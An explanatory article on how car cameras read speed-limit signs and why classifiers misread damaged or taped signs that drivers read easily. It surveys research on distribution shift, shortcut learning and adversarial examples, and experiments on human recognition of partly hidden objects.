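# Why people can read a damaged speed-limit sign when machine vision may not

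## How a camera system reads a speed-limit sign

In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported that the camera in a 2016 Tesla read a 35 mph speed-limit sign as 85 after they lengthened the middle bar of the 3 with about two inches of black tape. They had looked for alterations that would leave a person certain the sign showed 35 (Stumpf, 2020, *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*).

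The function at fault was traffic sign recognition (TSR), which finds road signs in camera images and identifies them. TSR is now common. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of it in the manuals or on the websites of at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. New cars in the European Union must also have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which shows the driver the current limit and either warns a speeding driver or slows the car. Carmakers do not disclose the inner workings of these systems, so what follows draws on published research systems and external tests of production cars.

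### From the camera frame to the dashboard

The camera sits high on the windscreen, usually near the rear-view mirror, and is also used for lane keeping and cruise control, according to SlashGear's *How Does Your Car Know When The Speed Limit Changes?*. A sign 200 metres away may cover only 10 by 10 pixels, according to Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm. At 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, the car covers that distance in under seven seconds, and the digits are legible for only part of that time.

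The software first marks where in the frame a sign stands, usually with a rectangle. In Edge-TSR, a research system that Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks*, the detector locates signs without identifying which sign each one is. The system then discards rectangles too small to be worth classifying. A detector can miss signs or mark things that are not road signs, such as advertisements. Lazar and colleagues report that their system, which adds a laser scanner (lidar) to the camera, missed only 0.49% of the signs that human annotators had marked. However, that figure comes from Qualcomm's private data and does not include signs that were found but misread.

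Edge-TSR then cuts out the rectangle with a margin around it, resizes it and passes it to a classifier, which assigns it to one of 41 classes of sign. This is the step where a 35 can be misclassified as an 85. Some designs merge detection and classification into a single network, partly for speed, as in *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026).

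Any one frame may be blurred or half blocked by a lorry, so the system combines readings from several. Edge-TSR keeps the last five classifications of each sign and takes the most frequent. Once a label has turned up often enough, with a high enough average score, the system locks it and changes it only on strong contrary evidence. Mishra and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over judging each frame alone. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a research system for roadworks that accepts a limit only after tracking the sign for at least 15 frames with 80% agreement on the number. Combining frames works well against a passing blur but should help less against tape or fading, which are there in every frame.

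Production cars retain a detection for much longer. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. All three of the tested cars that could read speed limits still displayed the limit, even after a minute with no sign in view. The limit appeared only as the car passed the sign's position, where a new limit would take effect. An attacker who wants to keep a real sign off the display therefore has to defeat the camera throughout the approach, while one who wants to display a false limit has to fool it only once. Ordinary damage probably has similar effects. A car may need only one clear second to read a faded sign, but it may also retain a single wrong reading.

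The system must also determine whether the sign applies to the car. The filter that Lazar and colleagues built drops signs seen from behind and signs outside the drivable area, and a further classifier checks, for example, whether a limit for one lane applies to the car's lane. Without a good filter, the camera can read a number correctly and still mislead the driver. On a test drive in Prague for Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?* ("How does sign reading in a car work?"), the car's system picked up a limit of 100 from a sticker on a bus.

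The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA, lets a system obtain the speed limit from observed signs, signals sent by roadside infrastructure or electronic map data. Manufacturers may combine these sources. The systems that perform well use maps as well as cameras, according to *New legislation will boost availability of digital speed limit information* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC). When the map and camera disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. Hana Stolařová, who leads development of the function at the supplier Valeo, told Auto.cz that the carmaker decides which of the two to trust more.

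The dashboard display is therefore the output of the whole chain. In the regulation, the "applicable" speed limit is the legal one for that road and vehicle type, and the "perceived" speed limit is the one the system has arrived at. If the system has no perceived limit, it may show an assumed one, but only with a question mark. The 2025 Nissan Juke manual has different symbols for the latest detected limit, the national limit and no information. In some cars the number also goes to the cruise control, or to an ISA function that cuts engine power.

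A sign-reading error occurs when the camera software misses a legible sign or puts it in the wrong class. A system error is any mismatch between the limit the car shows and the limit in force. Many system errors involve no misreading. The map may be out of date, or, as Tesla's *Speed Assist* page in the Model S manual warns, the car may show the limit of an adjacent road. A wrong number on the display therefore does not by itself show that the camera misread the sign. Map data can also override a misreading, so the display may be right even when the camera software was wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires access to the camera's own output, or a test in which only the sign changes.

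### How a classifier turns pixels into scores

The software receives the cropped sign as a grid of numbers. A crop of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours has 12,288 of them. The classifier is a long calculation that turns these numbers into one raw score per class, using a large set of adjustable values called weights.

Engineers set the weights by training on labelled images. GTSRB, a widely used German collection, has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes (*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024). The weights start out more or less arbitrary. For each batch of images, the training program compares the scores with the correct labels, works out which small change to each weight would have raised the score of the right class, and makes that change. It goes through the collection many times. Nobody writes a rule for telling a 3 from an 8, so the system can use any feature that separates the classes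 in the training images.

A standard formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. Suppose there are three classes, 35, 45 and 85, and an intact 35 sign gets raw scores of 4, 2 and 1. The share for 35 is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹), or about 0.84. Now suppose a mark on the sign raises the raw score for 85 from 1 to 5 without changing the others. The share for 85 becomes 0.71, the share for 35 drops to 0.26, and the classifier answers 85, even though the evidence for 35 is as strong as before. The usual measure of error in training, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's share. In this example, the loss is 0.17 for the intact sign and 1.35 for the marked one. Training reduces the loss, but only for images in the training set.

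Because the shares always add up to one, some class always has the largest share, even when the sign is illegible. Designers therefore have to include a way for the system to give no reading. Edge-TSR has an "unknown" class, and Lazar and colleagues train a separate model to sort detections into readable, unreadable and back of sign. A share of 0.84 measures how far one class outscores the others on the list, and doesn't mean that the classifier is right 84 times in 100.

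Only testing can show how well a trained model does on images unlike its training set. Such a difference between training images and images in use is called distribution shift, and it can reduce performance even when no sign is damaged. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on images from 14 European countries. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it found signs and placed rectangles around them, it scored 0.55 on that same collection and 0.38 on Qualcomm's images from more than 60 countries, although the sensors were identical. Further training on the Qualcomm images raised the second score to 0.65. Mishra and colleagues ran three published systems on continuous video instead of selected still images, and the systems' scores on a similar measure fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. High benchmark scores on clean still images are therefore weak evidence of how well a system will read signs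 from a moving car, and even weaker evidence when the signs are scratched.

### The kinds of model in use

Most of the evidence on people and machines concerns three families of model. One is the convolutional network (CNN), which applies small learned filters across the image, layer by layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations of these. The Edge-TSR classifier is a CNN with a widely used design called ResNet-50.

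A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and combines information across all of them, so distant parts of a sign can affect each other from the first layer on. Lazar and colleagues use a ViT called DINOv2 to judge a sign's readability and to grade how much of it is hidden, in five steps from 0 to 100%.

A vision-language model is trained on images and text together, and can match images with words or describe them. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used a model called LLaVA, trained only the connection between its vision and language parts, and had it generate the sign's name. *SignRAG* (Zhu, 2025) used no training on signs. One model describes the sign in words, a search finds the closest matches among reference designs for 303 Ohio signs, and a language model picks from those. General skill with images does not guarantee skill with signs. In *SignReasoner*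 (2026), the best model without special tuning reached 68.0% accuracy, though the test used complicated direction, lane and notice signs, which require far more than reading two digits.

### What can be wrong with a sign

In a field study for the North Carolina Department of Transportation, about 2.37% of inspected signs were damaged each year. People damaged 1.3% of signs beyond repair, and natural causes accounted for another 0.9%. The number of damaged signs standing at any time depends on how fast crews replace them. Different kinds of damage pose quite different problems for a classifier.

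Wear and fading change the colour and contrast of the whole sign face but mostly leave the digits where they were. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) lists bleached reds and yellows, dulled contrast and cracked lettering. Old signs may also reflect headlights poorly, so a sign that is good enough by day may not be at night.

Dirt, snow and branches hide part of the sign and leave the rest intact, so their effect depends on which part they cover. A branch across the rim makes little difference, but if a clump of snow covers the first digit, neither a driver nor a camera can recover that digit from the sign alone.

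Graffiti and stickers add new edges and shapes to the sign face, some of which may resemble parts of other digits, but the people who put them there were not targeting a vision model. How common they are depends on where one looks. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a project to generate artificial training images, found worn stickers often enough in real German images to include them in its synthetic signs. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) reports that, of 970 pairs of inspection images from National Highways, which runs England's main roads, only 20 were labelled "vandalised", compared with 184 labelled as having a detached or insecure sign face.

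An adversarial perturbation is a change chosen to make a model err while a person still sees the right thing. It may look just like vandalism, but somebody has searched for the shape and position that do the most harm. The McAfee tape is a borderline case, because the researchers began with four stickers designed against a classifier and simplified them until one plain strip was left. Success rates for chosen changes are a poor guide to how often ordinary damage causes errors, because the search skips the harmless places where a strip of tape could have gone.

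Rain, fog, glare and motion blur alter the image but not the sign. They affect intact and damaged signs alike, and may be gone a few frames later. Vision researchers use the term "corruption" for any degrading change that is not intended to fool a model, including weather, fading, dirt and casual graffiti.

The European Commission's regulation requires cars to recognise a speed-limit sign only if nothing covers it and it has no significant fading, bending, cracking or vandalism. The sign must also be in unobstructed view for at least one second, with no blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. A car that misreads badly faded signs can therefore still meet the requirement.

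### More errors, or different ones

How often a camera misreads signs is a separate question from whether it misreads the same signs as a driver. Suppose a driver and a camera each look at 100 damaged signs and each misread five. If they misread the same five, those signs are probably unreadable and need replacing. If the camera misreads five that the driver reads easily, the signs will look fine to inspectors, and the fault will show up only in the car. Researchers measure the overlap between their errors as error consistency. It can be low even when the camera makes fewer errors than drivers overall, so such a camera could still read 85 on a damaged sign that every driver reads as 35.

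## Theory: why a trained classifier can fail on a changed sign

Researchers have several explanations for why a classifier can label a sign 85 when drivers read it as 35. These explanations overlap, and more than one may apply to the same sign, but they differ on which signs will be misclassified and what would help.

### No guarantee outside the training images

Write x for an image and y for its correct label, and let P(x, y) be the distribution behind the training images, meaning how often each pairing of image and label turns up. Training looks for a classifier f that makes the average loss over P as small as possible:

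minimise E[L(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

On the road, the images come from a different distribution, Q(x, y). If Q contains images that P almost never produces, a low average loss under P does not limit the loss under Q.

Learning to handle rare damage barely lowers the average training loss. In the earlier example, the loss was 0.17 for an intact 35 sign and 1.35 for a marked one. If one training image in 10,000 has such a mark, the average loss is 0.1701, and handling every marked sign perfectly would lower it by little more than 0.0001. Without that improvement, the classifier's average loss would be 0.288 on roads where one sign in ten has such a mark.

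The distribution P(x, y) is the product of P(x), how common each image is, and P(y|x), how likely each label is given the image. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. Tape on signs comes close to a pure case because taped images become more common, but the right answer for any particular image stays the same. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists covariate shift beside semantic shift, which usually means that classes absent from training appear, such as a new kind of sign. Under covariate shift alone, a single classifier could in principle be right both in training and on the road, but training provides no basis for choosing that classifier over one that is right only on the training images.

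If classifiers fail mainly because some kinds of damage are scarce in the training set, errors should cluster on those kinds, and adding images of them should reduce the errors. However, this account doesn't predict which wrong answer a classifier will give or explain why drivers can read signs with damage they have never seen before.

### Cues that work until damage removes them

Many different rules can fit the same training images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) examine which one a network learns. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned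 location. Shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller, so nothing in those pictures favoured shape, the rule a person would choose.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on test images from the same distribution as the training images but fails on images from a different one. Engineers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, so a network that relies on a shortcut still scores well. One network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and did badly on scans from other hospitals.

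The usual training loss contributes to this because once a simple cue separates the classes, using further evidence reduces the loss very little. Adding training images rarely helps if the cue also holds in them. Architecture matters too. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit. A convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, though it could still use others.

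On a speed-limit sign, a 3 and an 8 differ mostly on the left, where the 8 closes its loops. A classifier could tell 35 from 85 using only a few pixels there. Mud over the right half of the digit would then not affect its answer, but a short strip of tape on the left could change it. If most of the 85 signs in the training set stood beside open highways, the classifier might also treat sky at the edge of the cropped image as evidence for 85. Both examples are conjectures about what a sign classifier might learn.

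Under this explanation, the harm depends more on which cue the damage affects than on how much of the sign it covers. The explanation is weak in that almost any error can be blamed on some shortcut afterwards. A proper test requires naming the cue first, then changing only that cue. People take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues mention students who learn a chapter by rote and do well in a multiple-choice exam. They also note that people recognise objects faster in an expected setting. But when that setting is missing, people's answers suffer much less than those of networks.

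### Many small changes that add up

A classifier can also fail when no single cue has changed much. The simplest case is a linear score, w·x, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Let the score be the lead of 85 over 35. Someone who may change each pixel by at most ε can raise the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. The total shift is

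ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixel values and m the average size of a weight. The change to each pixel stays tiny, but the shift in the score grows with the size of the image.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.01 (too little for most people to notice) and m is 0.05. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values, so the largest possible shift is 0.01 × 0.05 × 784, or about 0.39. A 64 by 64 colour crop has 12,288 values, so the shift can reach 6.1. In the earlier example, 35 scored 4 and 85 scored 1, so a shift of 6.1 would change the result but a shift of 0.39 would not. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. On the larger crop, it is about 0.06 if the weights are of similar size.

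In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that tiny chosen changes fool neural networks mainly because the networks behave almost linearly. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily. A deep network has no single set of weights that shows the worst direction, so they calculated which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in that direction, a deeper network misread 89.4% of the altered digits. They suggested that deep networks are vulnerable because designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train.

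That last step is in doubt. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along a straight line away from an image. It found significantly more non-linearity along the line towards the altered image than along a random one, the opposite of what the linear account assumes. The attack still works, but the arithmetic is exact only for linear classifiers. The arithmetic also assumes that the average weight stays the same as images get larger, which training does not guarantee.

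Unlike these attacks, tape changes a few pixels by a lot. The same sum still gives an upper limit. If tape covers 5% of the larger crop, it alters about 614 values, and if each can change by up to 1, the score can shift by at most 0.05 × 614, or about 31. The actual effect will be much smaller, because a strip of one colour cannot change every pixel in the most harmful direction. But a shift of just over 3 is enough to turn the 35 into an 85, so the strip should be harmless in most positions and cause a misreading in a few.

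### Features that predict well but break easily

The linear argument does not explain why the weights have the values they do. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small chosen changes work because classifiers rely on real patterns in the training images that help with classification but that people do not use.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

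E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robustly useful if some agreement remains after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A feature can be predictive but fragile. It might be a faint, fine-grained pattern that is slightly more common in one class than in the other. Ordinary training rewards only how well a feature predicts the class, so a network learns fragile features as readily as the outline of a digit.

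The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each training image very slightly so that an existing network put it in a wrong class, then gave the image that wrong label. To a person, the new training set looked like mislabelled photographs. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled images. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were chosen at random and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. The 43.7% result is the stronger evidence that the network learned from patterns people can't see, because a network that had learned only from the visible content of those images should have scored worse than guessing.

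Several researchers published objections the same year, and Ilyas and colleagues replied to them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that traces of ordinary, visible features had leaked into the altered images. A simple classifier he trained on robust features alone reached 23.5% on the random version, so part of that result does come from leakage, but it reached only 6.81% on the fixed version. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, left the images unaltered and labelled them with the mistakes of a half-trained network. A new network trained on these mistakes alone scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. He concluded that the labels pass on information about the old network, whether or not anyone alters the images. Ilyas and colleagues answered that this information consists of useful features, which is what their own paper claims.

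Nakkiran (2019) raised the objection that has lasted best, in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built changes that fooled one network but not a group of similar networks. They fooled their target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained network 0.8% of the time, while changes made in the standard way fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on his altered and relabelled images scored only 2.5% on the correct labels. Such changes exploit quirks of a single network and contain nothing useful about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but said they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause.

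The usefulness of fragile features also depends on the training method. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with ordinary labelled training and with three methods in which a network first learns from unlabelled images. With the least favourable method, fragile features in CIFAR-10 gave 31% of the accuracy of full images, compared with 79% for robust features. Li and colleagues regard fragile features as shortcuts tied to one way of training. If they are right, the fragile-feature explanation is largely a special case of the shortcut account, with cues too faint for people to see.

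More recent work suggests that both quirks and features are involved, and that their shares depend on the size of the change. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, compared the effect of altered images on the attacked network and on four others trained in the same way. Many of the smallest successful changes exploited quirks of the attacked network, while larger ones mostly used features that the networks shared. The researchers then cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images slightly. Images altered to exploit quirks went back to the correct label in about 86% of cases, but images altered in the standard way kept the wrong label in about 95%. A car approaching a sign sees it at changing sizes and angles, so a system that takes a vote over several frames should resist most changes that exploit quirks. It would have less protection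 against changes that exploit shared features. This is an extrapolation from small still photographs, and road tests would have to confirm it.

A deeper cause may lie in how the network represents features. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have units, which forces the features to overlap. Small changes to many overlapping features can then add up to a large false signal in another one. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, those with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training on altered inputs reduced both overlap and vulnerability. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could show only that more robust versions seemed to have less overlap, which they had to measure indirectly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability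 from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, also found in artificial settings that overlap is enough to create the weakness, and they present this as a complement to explanations based on the data. Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism.

The fragile-feature account leads to two testable predictions about road signs. Fading or slight blur can remove fine patterns while leaving the digits clear, so a classifier that depends on those patterns should lose accuracy on signs that drivers can still read easily. And if two manufacturers train their classifiers on similar images, an alteration that makes one misread a sign should often make the other misread it too.

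### What the driver knows about the street

These explanations all concern the cropped image of the sign. A driver also sees the street and knows roughly what limits such streets have. Bayes' rule shows how much that knowledge could matter. After the driver sees the sign, the odds of one limit over another equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence.

As an illustration, suppose the taped digit looks more like an 8 than a 3, so that the sign alone favours 85 over 35 by 4 to 1. Suppose also that, before the sign is seen, a limit of 85 is a thousand times less likely than one of 35 on this residential street. The odds of 85 against 35 are then 4 to 1,000, and the probability of 85 is 4/1,004, or about 0.4%. Without any knowledge of the street, starting from equal odds, the probability would be 4/5, or 80%. The driver and the camera could therefore reach opposite answers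 from the same evidence about the digit.

A classifier's starting odds come from how often each class occurs in its training set. If the set has as many 85s as 35s, the classifier in effect treats them as equally likely on every street. The crop removes most of the scene that could correct this. A map can supply the missing information, which is one reason to combine it with the camera. The driver may also recognise the tape as tape and discount the extra stroke because it is not part of the printed digit. This would reduce or eliminate the 4 to 1 ratio in favour of 85.

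Context can also mislead, for example when roadworks temporarily lower the limit to 25 on a street that the driver knows as a 35. Suppose the driver considers 25 a thousand times less likely than 35 before reading the sign. A clean sign might favour 25 by 100,000 to 1, which leaves odds of 100 to 1 for the correct reading. If dirt weakens the evidence to 50 to 1, the odds become 20 to 1 against 25, a probability of about 5%, and the driver wrongly carries on at 35. With the same evidence, a classifier that starts from equal odds would give 25 a probability of about 98%. A car can make the same mistake as the driver if it gives an outdated map more weight than its camera.

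Context probably doesn't explain most of the difference between people and machines. Geirhos and colleagues noted that people's answers stay fairly accurate when the usual setting is missing, and the McAfee researchers wanted alterations that would leave a person in no doubt about the sign itself. The direct test is to show people only the crop that the classifier receives. If they still read 35 with confidence, they don't need knowledge of the street to read the sign correctly.

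### Better training or a different kind of model

Engineers can collect better training images if those are at fault, but more data may not be enough if the problem is how these networks process any image. Psychologists and computer scientists have argued over the closely related question of whether such networks are good models of human vision.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that deep networks are not good models of human vision. Supporters of these models point out that they classify photographs more accurately than any other kind of model and best predict which images people get wrong. But a network can match people on a set of photographs while using different cues, because many cues occur together in ordinary photographs. Bowers and colleagues therefore want researchers to explain the results of psychological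 experiments that change one property of an image at a time, rather than compete for the best prediction score.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post sympathetic to this view, describes an experiment of that kind. A network seemed to classify figures as people do until the experimenters swapped the figures' upper and lower parts. People then changed their answer, but the network did not. Digits are also arrangements of strokes, so a classifier that detects which strokes are present but not how they fit together could misread a sign with an extra stroke.

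Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept much of the diagnosis. They ran an online game in which people marked the parts of a photograph that identified the object, covering about a quarter of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. People marked the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars, whereas a vision transformer relied partly on the grass to recognise a hare. They also report that as networks became more accurate on ImageNet, the parts they relied on had begun to resemble people's choices less. This is evidence against the idea that higher accuracy alone will make networks see as people do.

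Linsley and Serre disagree with Bowers and colleagues, who, as they read them, attribute the problem to the architecture of the networks. Linsley and Serre blame the training images and the goal of the training, since people learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes and presumably with different goals. Their best evidence is that adding the marks from the game to the training made the parts of the image that leading networks used significantly more like the parts people used. Training can therefore correct at least some of the mismatch without a new kind of network. This result doesn't show that the corrected networks would read damaged signs better, or that a network could learn where people look without being told. Linsley and Serre concede that an entirely new class of models may be necessary, but say that no alternative yet rivals people on visual tasks.

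Other researchers are divided. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend deep networks as a general framework that researchers can extend to cover particular psychological findings. Slagter (2023) sides with Bowers and colleagues, arguing that human perception is active and guided from the top down, whereas the usual networks passively receive images. The controlled tests that Bowers and colleagues call for sometimes find similarities between networks and people. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* varied the strength of the visual signal and found that people and CNNs responded in the same way.

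A carmaker needs a camera that reads signs correctly, whether or not it sees as people do. Training could therefore solve the practical problem even if Bowers and colleagues are right about human vision. To find out, researchers can test whether broader training helps with kinds of damage that were not in the training set. If each new kind of damage needs its own training images, the networks are still learning damage case by case, which drivers don't have to do.

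## Experiments on people: how human vision copes with missing and damaged parts

When a branch hangs in front of a speed-limit sign, a driver still sees a whole sign with a branch across it. People perceive a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever covers it, even though no light from the hidden part reaches the eye. Psychologists call this amodal completion. Researchers have measured how little of an object people need to see to recognize it, how much longer recognition takes when part of it is hidden, and how early in life the ability appears.

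### Recognising objects from fragments

*Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983) reports evidence that four-month-old infants can perceive a partly hidden object as whole. Each infant watched a rod with a block hiding its middle until the infant lost interest. The block was then removed, and the infant saw either an unbroken rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them. Those who had seen the rod's two ends move together behind the block looked longer at the separate pieces, which suggests that they had taken the ends for a single rod. Infants who had seen a motionless rod did not look longer at the pieces. Adults can complete objects even in still pictures, but movement may help drivers too, because a branch in front of a sign shifts against the digits as the car approaches, whereas tape on the sign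 does not.

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017), Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues showed 21 adults pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruit and vehicles for 25 to 150 milliseconds, with only randomly placed patches of each object visible. The adults chose the right category 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible, and 59% of the time when only about 10% was. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

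The participants in that experiment had seen partly hidden chairs and animals all their lives, so Tang and colleagues ran another with shapes that nobody had seen before. People could still sort these shapes when shown only fragments. This suggests that people do not need practice with damaged versions of each kind of object, at least when the damage consists of missing parts.

People did better when a black surface appeared to cover the missing parts than when those parts were absent. A visible cover, such as mud or snow on a sign, shows the driver where information is missing, but paint that has flaked off or faded into the background may not.

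### Cutting the processing short

Signals from the eye pass through a chain of visual areas in the brain. This one-way pass, called feedforward processing, seems to be enough to recognise a whole object within about 150 milliseconds. The brain also has recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier areas or sideways within the same area. Recurrent signals take extra time, so researchers can try to interrupt them with backward masking, in which they show an image briefly and then put a high-contrast pattern in the same place.

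In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the mask reduced accuracy on whole objects only at the shortest viewing times, but it severely reduced accuracy on fragments at viewing times of up to 100 milliseconds. In *Beyond core object recognition*, Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019) found a similar difference when black circles covered part of the object. Sixteen people saw a camel, deer, car or motorcycle for 34 milliseconds, and in some trials a mask followed 17 milliseconds later. The mask made people less accurate when the object was partly covered but had no significant effect when the object was fully visible.

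Rajaei and colleagues also recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity in 15 people as they viewed such images. They trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which object a person was looking at. For fully visible objects, its accuracy rose above chance 79 milliseconds after the image appeared and peaked at 139 milliseconds. When circles covered 60% of the object, those times rose to 123 and 199 milliseconds. When a mask followed the covered object, the classifier never did reliably better than chance. It also failed when 80% of the object was covered, even without a mask. People could still name the object more often than by guessing, so the recordings evidently miss some of the information the brain uses.

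Tang and colleagues found similar evidence using electrodes inside the brains of patients with epilepsy, where responses to fragments came about 50 milliseconds later than responses to whole objects. Masking also tended to do the most harm to recognition of the images with the longest delays. The correlation was weak (0.37), but the delays and the masking effects came from different people, and each delay was measured only once.

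A late response could be a weak one that takes longer to stand out from the noise. Rajaei and colleagues tested this by training the classifier on recordings for visible objects and applying it to recordings for covered objects, and vice versa. The results fitted a real delay better than a weaker signal. The effect of masking is also ambiguous, because a mask can disrupt the feedforward pass as well as recurrent processing. According to *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014), however, a mask disrupts the feedforward pass only when it follows the image much sooner than it did in these experiments.

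In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) accept that recognising hidden objects involves processing that extends over time, but say that neither the delays nor the masking proves that recurrent connections are responsible. The extra time would in any case matter little to a driver, because a car at 35 mph travels less than a metre in 60 milliseconds.

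### Recognising what is in the way

Kang and colleagues raise the possibility that the brain uses the extra time to identify the object in front, then uses that knowledge to account for the odd appearance of the object behind. They call this explaining away. A driver who discounts a strip of tape on a digit may be doing something similar.

An online experiment tested whether people can name a partly hidden object more easily if they have just seen the object covering it. Before each picture, people saw a single object, which was either the one about to appear in front or a randomly chosen one. Seeing the covering object first raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.5% and shortened the average response from 0.974 to 0.935 seconds. The benefit appeared at low, medium and high levels of covering. Ordinary priming, in which seeing an object makes people quicker to recognise it again, would not easily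 explain this, because the preview showed the object that people were not supposed to name.

The gain of four percentage points is small, and only 41 of the 182 participants passed the checks on attention and response times. The result supports the idea that explaining away is one of the things that helps people recognize hidden objects, but people could name most of the objects without a useful preview.

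Ramírez-Haro, Moerel and colleagues (2026), in *The neural processes of illusory occlusion in object recognition*, tested whether an illusory cover would also help people recognise an object. They placed discs with missing wedges around a partial picture of the object. When the wedges lined up, people saw the edges of a triangle or square that was not there, and the object seemed to lie behind it. Turning the discs out of line removed the illusion but left the visible part of the object unchanged. Two groups, of 112 and 55 people after exclusions, saw each picture for 100 milliseconds. One group judged whether the object was biological, and the other whether it matched a word. The illusion made no difference to performance on either task.

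Ramírez-Haro and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 29 people. Information about the partial object appeared earlier in the recordings than information about the illusory shape shown alone. The illusion may therefore have formed too late to help, although the researchers interpret the results as showing that the brain handles the two problems independently. The results count against the simple idea that anything that looks like a cover improves recognition, but they do not contradict the benefit of a real, visible cover.

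### How much children need to see first

If adults can recognize objects in damaged images because they have spent decades seeing things in rain, in poor light and behind other objects, young children should do much worse. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. In two experiments, 94 children and six adults saw distorted photographs for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and pointed to one of 16 categories. The researchers made up to 35% of the pixels black or white at random in one experiment and warped the images to different degrees in the other.

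Accuracy rose with age, most of all between the 4–6 and 7–9 age groups. But the youngest children also made more mistakes on undistorted photographs. They recognised only 36% of the clocks, for example, compared with 97% for adults. Relative to their own scores on undistorted images, they lost about as much accuracy as adults did when the researchers added noise, and nearly as little when the researchers warped the images. Much of the age difference came from a few categories that the youngest children did not yet know well. Like adults, the children relied mainly on an object's shape.

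Each experiment had only three adults, which makes the adult scores imprecise. The researchers also left out photographs that fewer than two adults had recognised in earlier work, to avoid discouraging the children. The comparison between age groups is more reliable than any claim that a five-year-old matches an adult exactly.

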